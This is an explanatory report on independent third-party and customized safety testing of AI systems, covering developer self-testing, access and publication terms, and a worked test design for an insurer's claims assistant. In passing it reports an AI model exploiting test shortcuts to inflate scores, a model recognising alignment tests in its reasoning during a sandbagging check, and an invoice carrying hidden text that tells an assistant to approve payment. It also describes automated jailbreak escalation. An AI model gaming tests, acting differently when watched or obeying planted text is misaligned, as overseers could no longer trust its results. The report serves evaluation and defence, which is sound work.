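# Independent third-party AI safety testing and customized testing standards

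## What third-party AI testing is and what makes it independent

In third-party AI testing, an AI product is evaluated by an organization that neither built it nor uses it. This matters most to companies that buy or license AI, which usually learn about its safety from tests that the seller ran or commissioned. Some people argue that these buyers need independent tests fitted to their own use. Others would rely mainly on developers' own tests, one shared standard, outsiders working inside AI companies, or government-licensed testers.

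A bank that licenses a language model to run a customer chatbot also gets the developer's safety report, which scores, for example, how often the model refused to help with weapons or produced hateful text. The bank learns something from these scores about the model under the settings the developer chose, but nothing about whether its chatbot will quote the wrong overdraft fee, because the developer has never seen the fee table. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a developer's own guide, says that a safety claim "is only as sound as the eval [evaluation] behind it", and unless an outsider has repeated the tests, the bank takes the scores on trust. Rumman Chowdhury, the head of the testing group Humane Intelligence, described the standard practice as one where "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", in a talk covered by Stanford HAI's *Strengthening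 AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024).

### The parties and the thing they test

The developer is the company that trained the model. The bank is the deployer, the company or public body that puts an AI system to use. Because it licensed the model rather than building one, it also counts as an enterprise in this report. A test is third-party if the tester is neither the developer nor the deployer. Standard-setters publish the procedures that testers follow. One is Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), whose *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) is a set of voluntary guidelines for products built on large language models (LLMs).

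The regulator decides what the bank must be able to show, but for a US bank, little of that is specific to chatbots. The OCC, the federal office that supervises national banks, left generative AI out of its April 2026 guidance on model risk and announced that it and two other agencies would ask for information about it. As the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out, banks' general risk-management expectations still apply to such tools. The guidance does not specify which tests would be enough to meet them.

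An AI system is a model (the trained network) together with its instructions, data, tools, filters and users. Customers only interact with the whole system. IMDA lists its usual parts: a filter on the customer's input, a system prompt (standing instructions that set tone and limits), a store of documents from which the software retrieves facts, and a filter on the output. A fault in any of these can cause a bad answer even when the model is sound. *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant*, by the testing firm Resaro, found that the same model could pass or fail tests for invented facts depending on the prompts and subject matter. Resaro sells tests of this kind, so it has a commercial interest in the finding.

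Testing a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, for catastrophic risk differs from testing a bank's chatbot. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of large developers, describes outside assessment of frontier models as a check on critical capabilities and on the measures that contain them. A frontier model's tester might ask whether a skilled attacker could get real help breaking into a network, and tries hard to elicit the most dangerous behavior the model is capable of. The chatbot's tester checks whether ordinary customers consistently get correct and lawful answers. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a Singapore pilot that matched 17 deployers with 16 testing firms because most work at the time concerned foundation models rather than finished applications.

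Third-party testing work can produce evaluations, audits and certificates, which are easy to confuse. An evaluation measures what a model or system does under set conditions, such as how many of 200 questions it gets wrong. An audit checks a company's claims, practices or systems against stated criteria, and may include evaluations as well as documents and interviews. A certificate is an organization's statement that a product or company met a published standard on a certain date. The bank's supplier could hold a certificate for how it manages AI risk even if no one had tested the bank's chatbot.

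### One test, step by step

PwC, the accounting and consulting firm, tested a tool at Standard Chartered that drafts personalised emails for relationship managers to send to clients (AI Verify Foundation, 2025). This application test was fairly careful, but it also shows how much discretion a tester has at each step, which a tester with a reason to please somebody could use to skew the results.

The tester first chooses which risks to test. The pilot listed nine, and the testing of the email tool covered two: breaches of the bank's internal rules, and damage to trust or reputation. It left out the other seven, including disclosure of client data and mis-selling of financial products. That may well be sensible for a tool whose drafts go to a manager for review, but a tester with a conflict of interest could get a clean result by leaving out the risk that the system handles worst.

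Next, the tester needs cases, which are the inputs it will feed to the system. Standard Chartered supplied 20 synthetic customer profiles with two drafts for each, and the two firms made more together, including unusual ones. This was a customized test, with cases and criteria set for one deployer's use and rules. A shared standard, by contrast, is a published test or procedure that testers apply in the same way to many products. It removes the freedom to pick easy cases, but public cases can end up in a model's training data, and the score then partly reflects memorization.

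The number of test cases matters as much as their content. IMDA suggests 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, which is enough to catch common faults. But if a chatbot gives a harmful answer once in a thousand conversations, a test of 100 prompts will find no failures about 90% of the time (0.999 to the power of 100), so a tester can truthfully report zero failures by running few prompts. IMDA also estimates that catching a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts. That figure is too low, because 10,000 prompts give about a 63% chance of seeing even one such failure. Reaching 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000.

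Next the tester runs the system. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses the word "harness" for everything around the model that lets it carry out a task, such as prompts, tools, memory and retries. These settings greatly affect results. In a simulated hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%. In a frontier test like this one, a set-up that is too limited can make a dangerous model look harmless. In an application test, the temptation is to use a more generous set-up than customers get. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, asks that tests of customer-facing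 applications approximate real prompts, interaction style and difficulty. At Standard Chartered, the drafts were extracted from the tool by hand in the bank's own environment, and the bank then passed them to PwC. This arrangement would have allowed the bank to hold some drafts back, though nothing suggests that it did.

Grading is the fourth step. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* outlines a test similar to the chatbot case, in which an AI agent (a system that acts through tools) must handle a refund for a frustrated customer. Code checks whether the agent verified the customer's identity and whether a refund of no more than $100 went through, while a second model uses written criteria to judge whether the agent showed empathy. Checking the end state matters because an agent may report a booking that isn't in the database. PwC relied largely on a language model for grading and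 compared its marks with those of human experts on a subset of drafts. The International Network recommends this check for automated scoring generally.

Stricter grading can halve a test result. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given reliability, based on how long they take a human. Its first figure for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, according to OpenAI. The figure fell to about 6 hours when reviewers excluded successes the model had achieved by exploiting shortcuts in the test.

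The tester then compares the scores with a pass mark. IMDA holds that no universal mark exists, since an app for medical diagnosis needs higher accuracy than one for general enquiries, and leaves each organization to set its own. Anyone who sets the mark after seeing the scores can pass any system. The choice of measure can also change the result, and is harder to notice. An agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts will get three out of three right only about 42% of the time, as Anthropic calculates, but will get at least one of three right about 98% of the time. The lower figure is the appropriate one for a bank whose customers all expect the right answer. A frontier test of hacking ability should use the higher figure, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

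The last step is the report. OpenAI wants it to state the claim under test, the exact system and settings, the budget, and the checks for anything that could distort the score. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), asks for enough detail that other evaluators can repeat the work where feasible. A back-check is a second test of the same thing by another party, to see whether the first tester reported truthfully. PwC and Standard Chartered disclosed a good deal about their method, including that it took about 520 hours of PwC's time and 100 of the bank's. But they kept the findings confidential, so no outsider can back-check them.

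### Four parts of independence

A tester with a conflict of interest has a reason to use all this discretion. A tester's independence from the company it tests depends on who pays, who chooses the method, what the tester may see, and who controls publication.

People usually think of money first when they consider whether a tester is independent. The developer may pay for the test, or the deployer, or neither. Philanthropy has helped to fill the gap so far, though Tech Policy Press calls it unpredictable and insufficient. Free computing credits and discounted access are also forms of financial support. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) discusses private bodies that a government would license to judge whether a developer or product meets a safety goal. It treats their financial conflicts as manageable through disclosure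 and recusal, but considers political and ideological conflicts harder to identify and contain.

Control over method covers everything from choosing which risks to test to setting the pass mark. OpenAI advises the outsiders who test its models for dangerous capabilities, and asks them to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding tool. The advice is meant to make the tests stronger, and a tester who ignored it might well underrate the model, but it still comes from the company being tested.

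A tester's access limits what it can find. Apollo, an outside evaluator, checked whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose if high scores might block its release or lead to the removal of some of its abilities. The model answered correctly, which would be reassuring if Apollo had seen only the answers. But Apollo could also read the model's reasoning traces, the record of its intermediate reasoning, and OpenAI reports that 52% of those samples showed moderate or stronger signs that the model recognized an alignment test. Embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a developer with access close to that of its staff, should see even more. However, researchers told NPR, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that OpenAI's version falls far short of what the company promised. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) also warns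 that a developer with too much control over an evaluator's access, notes or records can undermine the independence of the assessment.

Other people learn a test's result only if it is published. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before the findings are published. Security researchers commonly allow this too, because early publication can help attackers. Without a firm deadline, though, a company could delay the publication of a bad result indefinitely.

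A tester can be strong on one of these and weak on another. PwC built its own tests and graders, but it worked on outputs that the client had produced, and its findings stayed private. *IBIB* (2026), a ranking of eleven enterprise AI systems, was free of the tested companies on all four counts. Its authors took no credits, discounts or early access from any vendor, paid the $245.99 bill for running the models with funds from their employer, Iterate.ai, and published without consulting the companies they ranked. But they still had a stake in the outcome, because Iterate.ai sells enterprise AI systems and competes with several of those companies. The test documents are also private, which the paper lists as a serious limitation.

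### Who designs the test and who runs it

Who owns the infrastructure a test runs on is a more basic matter than the four parts. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an independent evaluation as one in which evaluators can use their own judgement on method and interpretation, and communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. It also requires that evaluators be able to run and repeat the tests, and that their institution last long enough to keep doing so.

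Their framework, PAAI, takes its name from Power, Access, Adequacy and Independence. Power has two halves. Design authority is the say over which harms, tasks, measures and scoring rules the test uses. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test needs. Access covers the terms of supply, such as how long it lasts and whether the supplier can withdraw it. Adequacy concerns whether the test is rigorous enough and fits the setting it claims to describe. Independence is then the tester's ability to choose a target, run the test, publish and carry on without anybody's approval. Crossing the two halves of power gives four positions:

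| | Tester controls the infrastructure | Others control the infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester controls the design** | Constrained independence: limited mainly by resources (Sunbird AI, Uganda) | Dependent innovation: designs the test but cannot sustain it alone (the AfroBench language benchmark) |
| **Others control the design** | Execution without design: runs tests that others wrote (EU AI Office) | Extractive collaboration: contributes data, labour or some tasks (Kenya's AI Safety Institute) |

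Adan and colleagues applied the scheme to twelve African evaluation projects and to three joint testing exercises by government AI institutes. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but there is no record of it running a model. The scoring used the lead institutes' instruments, which were least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Canada also has no documented model runs in any of the three exercises, so national income does not explain why some institutes have none. Among the African projects, none with design authority alone was rated above "partial" for independence, and the two rated "high" also controlled their infrastructure.

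That last pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. As Adan and colleagues acknowledge, the link is partly a result of the definition of independence used here, which includes the ability to run tests. Public documents also cannot show whether Kenya or Canada chose its role. The distinction is still useful, and it also applies to application testing. PwC's role at Standard Chartered is close to dependent innovation, because PwC designed most of the test and the bank ran the tool. A bank that wants more from its tester can give it a login to the version of the chatbot that customers use and the right to retest whenever the developer changes the model.

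## The case for keeping developers' own tests at the center

The largest frontier developers want outside testers to supplement their own safety tests, not replace them, and the White House broadly agrees. Their argument concerns frontier models and catastrophic risk, and applies only partly to an application like a bank's chatbot.

### What developers can do that outsiders cannot

A developer knows what went into its model, how each round of training changed it, and how earlier versions went wrong. Outsiders with a login and a few weeks have to work much of this out for themselves, and some tests are beyond them altogether. For example, OpenAI released gpt-oss with open weights, so anyone can download and retrain it. OpenAI first did this itself, to see how dangerous the model could become if a malicious user retrained it to help with biological or cyber attacks. OpenAI's *Strengthening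 our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) argues that few organizations outside the major labs have the infrastructure and expertise for such experiments. A weaker outside attempt might well have made the model look safer than it was.

Developers can also test earlier. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes a usual two-stage procedure run by internal teams. The developer first checks whether the model crosses a capability threshold, such as giving substantial help with developing a biological weapon. If it does, the developer adds safeguards and tests whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue training or release the model. A test meant to stop training has to happen during training, when outsiders rarely have access.

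Another argument for relying on developers' own tests is the need for secrecy. To measure what a model could do without its safeguards, testers need a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request, even a harmful one. Each outside login to that version adds another access point to secure. Detailed descriptions of the safeguards could also help attackers, so a developer may be unable to share everything an outsider would need to repeat a test exactly.

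A developer that finds a problem can retrain the model, tighten a filter or hold back the release, while an outside tester can only report it. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

Finally, competent outsiders are scarce. The Frontier Model Forum says that few organizations can test frontier models rigorously and securely, and that few experts are good both at drawing out a model's abilities and at a subject like virology. Without technical standards, testers' results are also hard to compare. A year later, Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) still reported doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence. In Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026), Eric Syphard, the head of AI at the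 contractor Booz Allen, complained that many evaluations don't measure how often a model creates software vulnerabilities or how much its answers vary with the prompt. But immature science is a problem for developers' tests too, so this argument is weaker than the others.

### The role the industry gives outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum gives outside assessors three functions, which it calls confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

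If a developer reports that its model falls just short of the threshold for automating AI research, an outsider could check this by rerunning the tests that decided the matter, reviewing whether they measure the right ability, or examining the whole argument from the scores to the conclusion. The Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that reruns often reveal "subtle but important issues", such as mistakes in running the test or scores that depend on small changes in wording, which means insiders miss such problems fairly often. Each check also misses some problems. A reviewer who only reads the test design can't catch an error in running it, and a reviewer of the safety argument learns how the safeguards should work but not how they hold up under attack.

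Robustness work means testing the same safety claim by different methods. METR might apply its own long tasks, or a hired attacker might try to talk the model past its safeguards. Such attacks have shown that safety training often changes a model only superficially and leaves its harmful abilities accessible. But the results depend heavily on the attacker's skill, and the worst attacks may be discovered only after release. For some of this work, the Forum would also accept a sufficiently independent team inside the developer, which may be useful but isn't a third party.

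Supplementation means that outsiders contribute expertise or labor to the developer's own testing. A biosecurity specialist might design a test for the developer's internal use. This can improve the developer's tests a good deal, but it gives the public no independent way to check the developer's claims.

The Forum considers outside assessment most valuable when a model is near or past a threshold, when the developer relies on a new kind of safeguard, or when the subject is highly specialized or classified. For models far from any threshold, it suggests a targeted confirmation may be enough. This is a sensible way to ration scarce testers, but the developer's own tests determine how far away the threshold is, so a developer that underestimates its model will also call in too little outside scrutiny.

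The Forum's conditions for good third-party assessment are rigorous and well-documented methods, expertise in the relevant risk, adequate security, and access to the minimum information necessary. The developer decides what that minimum is. The Forum describes its members' practices and doesn't prescribe rules, so it sets no minimum testing period and gives assessors no right to publish.

### How OpenAI uses outside testers

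OpenAI sorts its work with outside parties into three forms that roughly match the Forum's functions. In independent evaluations, outside teams apply their own methods to a model before release. For GPT-5, the areas tested included long autonomous tasks, scheming (covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend), planning of laboratory work and offensive hacking. Testers in biology and hacking tried the model with and without its safeguards. Several groups could also read its reasoning traces, as Apollo later did for GPT-5.5.

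The second form is methodology review, which OpenAI chose for gpt-oss. Over several weeks, it showed outside assessors its retraining method and results, and they recommended changes. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response, so outsiders can evidently improve a test that they could not have run themselves. OpenAI also published which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the rest.

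OpenAI calls the third form subject-matter expert probing. For GPT-5 and the earlier ChatGPT Agent, a panel of experts tried their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model. They scored how much its guidance would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice, and noted where it gave detailed, step-by-step help and where it only summarized. OpenAI used their judgments to question its own estimate of how much the model could help a motivated beginner. A fixed set of exam questions would have captured this less well.

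The contracts leave a good deal of control with OpenAI. It offers to pay all its assessors, in money or computing credits, and some decline. It promises that payment never depends on the result, which removes the most direct incentive to please OpenAI, although an assessor may still hope for another contract. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. The contract excerpts it has published define both the assessor's own work product and the terms of the agreement as confidential. OpenAI has approved critical technical work for publication, including METR's report on GPT-5, but under these terms an assessor with a damaging finding about an unreleased model needs OpenAI's permission to publish it.

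### What access looked like in late 2025

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared the outside testing of eight developers' models. Its findings describe testing at that time and rely partly on the companies' own survey answers.

| Developer and model | Longest continuous access before release | Deepest access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
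| OpenAI, GPT-5 | More than 2 weeks, at most 3 | Helpful-only or base model, without filters | After company review for pre-release work; free for independent tests of the released model |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No figure | Pre-release snapshots | After company review |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | More than 3 weeks, at most 5 | Model with safety filters off | Company staff wrote the reports |
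| xAI, Grok-4 | More than 5 weeks | Helpful-only or base model, without filters | After company review |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | No figure | Helpful-only or base model, without filters | Free after release |

The institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Longer access did not always mean more accountability. xAI reported the longest access but did not name its testers, so nobody could ask them what they had found. OpenAI's testers had less time, but they included METR, which published a full report, and government institutes from the US and the UK.

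Two or three weeks is short for a team that has to learn an unfamiliar model, build and run tests, and check surprising results. The outside tests of GPT-5 also finished only after OpenAI had deployed the model widely inside the company. They could still have influenced the public release, but they came too late to prevent harm from internal use, such as an AI agent misusing its access to company systems. xAI and Z.ai say they finished outside testing before wide internal deployment, so the late timing was avoidable.

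The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Its signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess each model for systemic risk, with adequate time, computing power and information. Adequate access can include a model's activations and gradients, which are numbers computed inside the network as it runs and learns. The deepest access the institute listed for GPT-5 was an ordinary programming interface, which does not normally expose these. The code exempts models that are as safe as one already proven safe, and developers that can't find a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts. The shortage of competent testers, one of the developers' main arguments, can therefore also be a legal excuse for not using independent evaluators.

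### The White House view

In September 2026 a White House official told Axios that companies have the most expertise in AI and understand what the government's voluntary testing framework requires of them. "These people are not 12-year-olds," the official said. Curi reported that the White House wanted the industry to find ways to police itself. Outsiders could not judge whether the companies understood the framework, because the White House had finalized it in August without releasing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

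On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the reports of both internal and external auditors. In the Forum's terms, this is mostly confirmation, because the developer builds and runs the controls and the outsider checks them. Trump defended the approach by citing complexity, saying it was very hard for somebody to come in and "get into these models". He called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, pointed out that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed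 the accord as a positive step in many ways but said questions remained open.

The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). Some large developers have separately promised to let outside evaluators into their operations, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines that promise.

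### Companies grading their own work

The obvious objection is that a developer loses money and time when its model fails a safety test, so it has a reason to choose easy tests, interpret the results generously or skip a check when a launch is near. Henry Papadatos, who runs the safety organization SaferAI, told Axios that the companies' voluntary measures are good but rest only on their goodwill, which is not enough. Some evidence supports this concern. According to Duball, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that led to a lawsuit against OpenAI. In company emails seen by the newspaper, executives called for faster testing. If that account is right, OpenAI had the inside knowledge and the power to act at once but did not use them.

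Defenders of developers' tests reasonably reply that no one has to take the grades on trust, because outsiders can rerun the decisive tests, try their own and publish disagreements. Developers also have reasons to grade honestly. Anthropic warned investors in its 2026 share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots, and a company that expects to be sued over a dangerous model would rather find the danger first. Outside evaluators are not automatically better. Some have close personal ties to the companies they test, though METR takes no funding from frontier labs. How such conflicts affect the results is an empirical question. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most serious risks, or protect AI companies more than people.

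This reply shows that developers' tests are indispensable. No outsider can match a developer's knowledge or its ability to test throughout training, and replacing internal tests would make frontier models more dangerous. But it doesn't show that those tests should settle whether a model is safe enough to release. The reply depends on outsiders' ability to rerun tests and publish disagreements, and in 2025 the developers largely controlled both. Some developers now accept that more is needed. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reported that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) goes further and calls for mandatory government tests of the most advanced models before release, in addition to internal and third-party work.

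The case is much weaker for applications. With a bank's chatbot, the bank, rather than the model's developer, knows the fee table, can test every new version and can switch the chatbot off. If inside knowledge is the reason to put a party's tests at the center, the bank's tests would belong there, and the bank would be evaluating its own product unless it hired an outside tester.

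## The case for enterprises commissioning customized tests

An insurer that adds a language model to its claims service can hire an outside firm to test the result against the insurer's own policies, customers and legal duties. Supporters of customized tests want enterprises to do this routinely instead of relying on the developer's scores. Their argument concerns applications, not catastrophic risk from frontier models, and has four premises and a conclusion:

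1. The harm an AI system can do depends on how people use it.
2. The developer does not know how each customer will use its model.
3. The deployer bears the loss when the system fails.
4. The seller gains from a favorable test result.
5. So the deployer should commission its own tests.

### How well the premises hold

Harm varies a great deal with use. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), on the Singapore pilot, gives several examples. A wrong polyp count can make an otherwise good summary of a colonoscopy report useless. Fourtitude, which makes a customer service chatbot for Malaysian public bodies and utilities, worried about answers that might offend religious, cultural or racial sensitivities. Changi Airport wanted to know how often its chatbot refused questions that it should have answered. These organizations would have learned little about such problems from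 a general safety score. But some harms, such as abusive language, are much the same everywhere, and testers in the pilot used standard benchmarks for those. The variation in harm therefore supports customizing only part of a test.

Developers of general-purpose models can't know how every customer will use them. *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, from the think tank CSIS, estimates that only about 2% of benchmarks relate to defense, and most of those cover text-based cyberattacks and biosecurity, not the military's everyday work. According to Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026), the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit wants a harness that can test any contractor's AI and show whether people working with AI do better than either alone. No developer could make that comparison without the Pentagon's staff and tasks.

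The premise that deployers understand their use better than the seller is weaker when the seller supplies a finished product. Five of the 17 applications in the Singapore pilot came from companies that sell to other businesses, including MIND Interview, whose tool screens job candidates. Such a company knows the task well, even if it hasn't seen each client's hiring rules. Deployers also don't fully understand their own use. Participants in the pilot found it hard to decide what to test, partly because nobody had automated these tasks before and there were few precedents for judging an outcome as good or bad.

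The claim that the deployer bears the loss is the weakest of the four. The customer usually suffers first, and the deployer pays only if the customer notices and complains or a regulator steps in. If an insurer's assistant wrongly tells people that their policy doesn't cover water damage, the insurer may even save money. An insurer that considered only its own losses would test more carefully for overpayment than for wrongful refusal. This matters because most people encounter AI through banks, news organizations and other deployers, as Miriam Vogel of EqualAI points out in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. A customized test should count harm to customers even when it costs the deployer nothing.

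Sellers gain from favorable results, but other parties have a stake too. A testing firm may profit from an alarming result that leads to more work. The deployer's own project team usually wants to launch, and could commission an easy test.

The premises show that someone who knows the use and doesn't work for the seller should design the test, but the deployer's own staff could fit that description. The case for hiring an outsider also depends on the premise that the staff may lack testing skills and may want the project to succeed.

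Companies that commission tests of the AI systems they deploy have easier access to those systems than outside testers have to frontier models. Frontier testers need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model. "You have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios. An insurer can give a tester a login to its own claims assistant. The tester then has much less reason to please the developer, though it may have a new reason to please the insurer.

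### Two companies that make the argument

Chatterbox Labs, a London company that makes software for testing AI models, argued for customized testing in a June 2025 article in The Register, a technology news site (Claburn, *Enterprises are getting stuck in AI pilot hell, say Chatterbox Labs execs*). Its technology chief, Stuart Battersby, advised companies to first decide "what is safe and secure for your use case". He said they should then distrust both the model vendor and the vendor of guardrails, which filter unsafe inputs and outputs, because "everyone will tell you it's super safe and secure". He also wanted companies to keep running tests based on what the AI service does, since even authorized users can make a system do damage. Danny Coleman, the chief executive, said that filters alone were not good enough.

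This is sensible advice, but Chatterbox sold the kind of testing it recommended. It also sold guardrails, according to Red Hat, the software company that later bought it, so Battersby's warning about guardrail vendors applied to Chatterbox too. Coleman said about 10% of enterprises had adopted AI, and he blamed the slow adoption partly on products that nobody knew to be safe. That may be true, but companies can also be slow to adopt a product because it is expensive or doesn't help them much.

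Syphard complained to Axios that evaluations neglect insecure code and sensitivity to the prompt. Booz Allen sells AI testing as well, so it has a commercial interest in this complaint, but it also has some evidence. In its May study of Chinese models (Booz Allen, 2026), five models wrote about 460,000 lines of code, and the Chinese models' code had more vulnerabilities when the prompt pointed to a US government user. A benchmark that only checks whether a program works would miss this. The study used English prompts and Booz Allen's own test platform, which the company promotes in the same document.

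Another Booz Allen test supports testing whole systems. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only Anthropic's Claude Mythos completed the task of breaking into a live network. A cheap harness then closed the gap between the models. Booz Allen concluded that the unit of risk is now the system rather than the model. This was a frontier test of what attackers could do, but application buyers face a similar problem because a ranking of bare models may not hold once a deployer puts software around them.

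Booz Allen also has ties to a developer. In June 2026 it announced a partnership with OpenAI to deploy AI in government agencies and businesses and to share what the two companies learn about models (Booz Allen, 2026). A company that hires Booz Allen to compare OpenAI's model with a competitor's should ask how the firm handles this conflict of interest.

### Chatterbox's work for Amazon

Chatterbox's published work with Amazon was for a developer, and Battersby had told enterprises to distrust developers' assurances. Amazon used Chatterbox's software, AIMI, while training Nova 2, a family of four models. The tests covered jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, and whether the models refused forbidden requests, but they did not cover any customer's application.

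*Testing GenAI models alongside model builds*, by Dupuy, Battersby and colleagues, describes how Chatterbox installed its software on Amazon's own network so that Amazon could have early versions tested without sending an unreleased model to an outsider. After each major checkpoint (a saved version of the model in training), a joint team from both companies ran the attacks. The software modified a hostile prompt step by step until the model gave a harmful answer or the variations ran out. The joint team met every two weeks and gave a separate training team only broad findings, such as which kinds of jailbreak had worked. Nobody at Amazon, including its staff on the joint team, saw the test prompts, so Amazon could not train the model to pass those particular prompts while leaving similar ones unsolved.

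*Integrating Safety Testing into GenAI Development*, a poster by Dupuy, Battersby and colleagues, gives a fuller account. Safety did not improve steadily during training. One intermediate version resisted attacks slightly better than a later version that was better at coding. Adding safety data did not bring a proportionate gain, partly because Amazon also had to stop the model from refusing harmless requests. Two versions with similar average scores had different weak spots, and combinations of attacks could succeed more often than single ones. As the models changed, the team also had to update the automated judge that marked their answers, to keep its accuracy above 95%.

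Deployers can use most of this. An insurer shouldn't assume that a new version of a model is safer than the last, and an average score may hide a serious weakness. But the evidence is thin. Chatterbox's two leaders are among the paper's four authors, and the published text contains unfinished sentences. The paper's claim that escalating attacks "guaranteed" real-world robustness is too strong. Red Hat later called the results stronger evidence of robustness and acknowledged that no testing can guarantee safety in every use. Nova's scores also improved on Amazon's separate internal tests, but Dupuy and colleagues accept that Chatterbox's work doesn't account for all of the improvement. They report no comparison with a model trained without that work, so how much Chatterbox contributed is unknown.

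The paper also describes Chatterbox's assessment as independent and "unbiased". Chatterbox provided useful outside expertise, and hiding the prompts gave it real control over the method. But its independence was limited. Amazon hosted the software, shared in the analysis and co-wrote the account, so Chatterbox was far from free to publish its own findings.

Red Hat's purchase of Chatterbox, announced on December 16, 2025, limits it further. Red Hat sells a platform on which companies run AI models. It is building Chatterbox's tests and guardrails into that platform and expects them to help customers move AI from trials into production. Chatterbox now belongs to a company that earns more when AI systems go live and whose parent, IBM, trains its own models. Under Battersby's rule, a bank that runs its chatbot on Red Hat's platform should no longer rely on Chatterbox's judgment that the chatbot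 is safe.

The software can still be useful, and there is no evidence that its results have changed. Red Hat's platform runs many companies' models, so Red Hat has less reason to favor any one of them. It also plans to release Chatterbox's technology as open source over time, which would let outsiders inspect how the tests work. A bank can reasonably use the tool if somebody without a stake in Red Hat's sales chooses the test cases and the pass marks.

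### Building a test for an insurer's claims assistant

A home insurer might use an AI assistant to answer questions about cover, take details of the damage and pass each claim to a human handler. The insurer could hire an outside tester to build a test with its claims staff.

A customized test starts with a list of the assistant's uses and users. For an insurer's assistant, one policyholder with a burst pipe may want to know what to do tonight, another may ask whether the policy covers a slow leak, and a builder may ask when the insurer will pay. Somebody may also pretend to be a policyholder. The list should include requests outside the assistant's job, such as tax advice. *OffTopicEval* (2025) offers a way to test these. It turned each language model it tested into 21 single-purpose agents, then checked whether each agent refused requests outside its job and accepted those within it.

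There will be too many possible risks to test them all. Some teams in the Singapore pilot started from a complete catalog of AI risks and rated each one for the application. Others asked what mattered most to the deployer and the people affected. The second approach is faster, but the insurer may later have to justify leaving a risk out, so it should probably use the catalog.

Next, the tester turns company rules and law into statements that a test can check. Nobody can test "treat claimants fairly" as it stands. The claims staff and a lawyer might replace it with these:

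- The assistant never tells a customer that the insurer has rejected a claim, because only a human handler may decide that.
- It takes the deadline for reporting damage from the customer's own policy.
- When it mentions an exclusion, it names the clause and explains how to ask for a review.
- It reveals nothing about a claim until it has confirmed the customer's identity.

Code can check the deadline, but a person or a second model has to judge whether an explanation is clear. *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (2026), which describes how to turn business requirements into tests, likewise notes that a single exact match is rarely enough.

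The rules can also come directly from a regulation. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) presents a test built on the international code for shipping dangerous goods by sea. It advises companies to base deployment decisions on a model's score for each task, not just its overall score. The insurer, for example, shouldn't let perfect answers about deadlines make up for wrong answers about exclusions.

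The tester then writes the cases. Ordinary cases can come from past claims with the names removed, in roughly the proportions that customers send them. Each has an answer that an experienced handler has approved. The tester adds unusual cases, such as a policy that changed the day before a flood. In hostile cases, a caller might ask for a neighbor's claim history, or a customer might upload a repair invoice with hidden text telling the assistant to approve payment. The test should also include reasonable requests that the assistant might wrongly refuse, because a system that refused everything would pass all the hostile cases.

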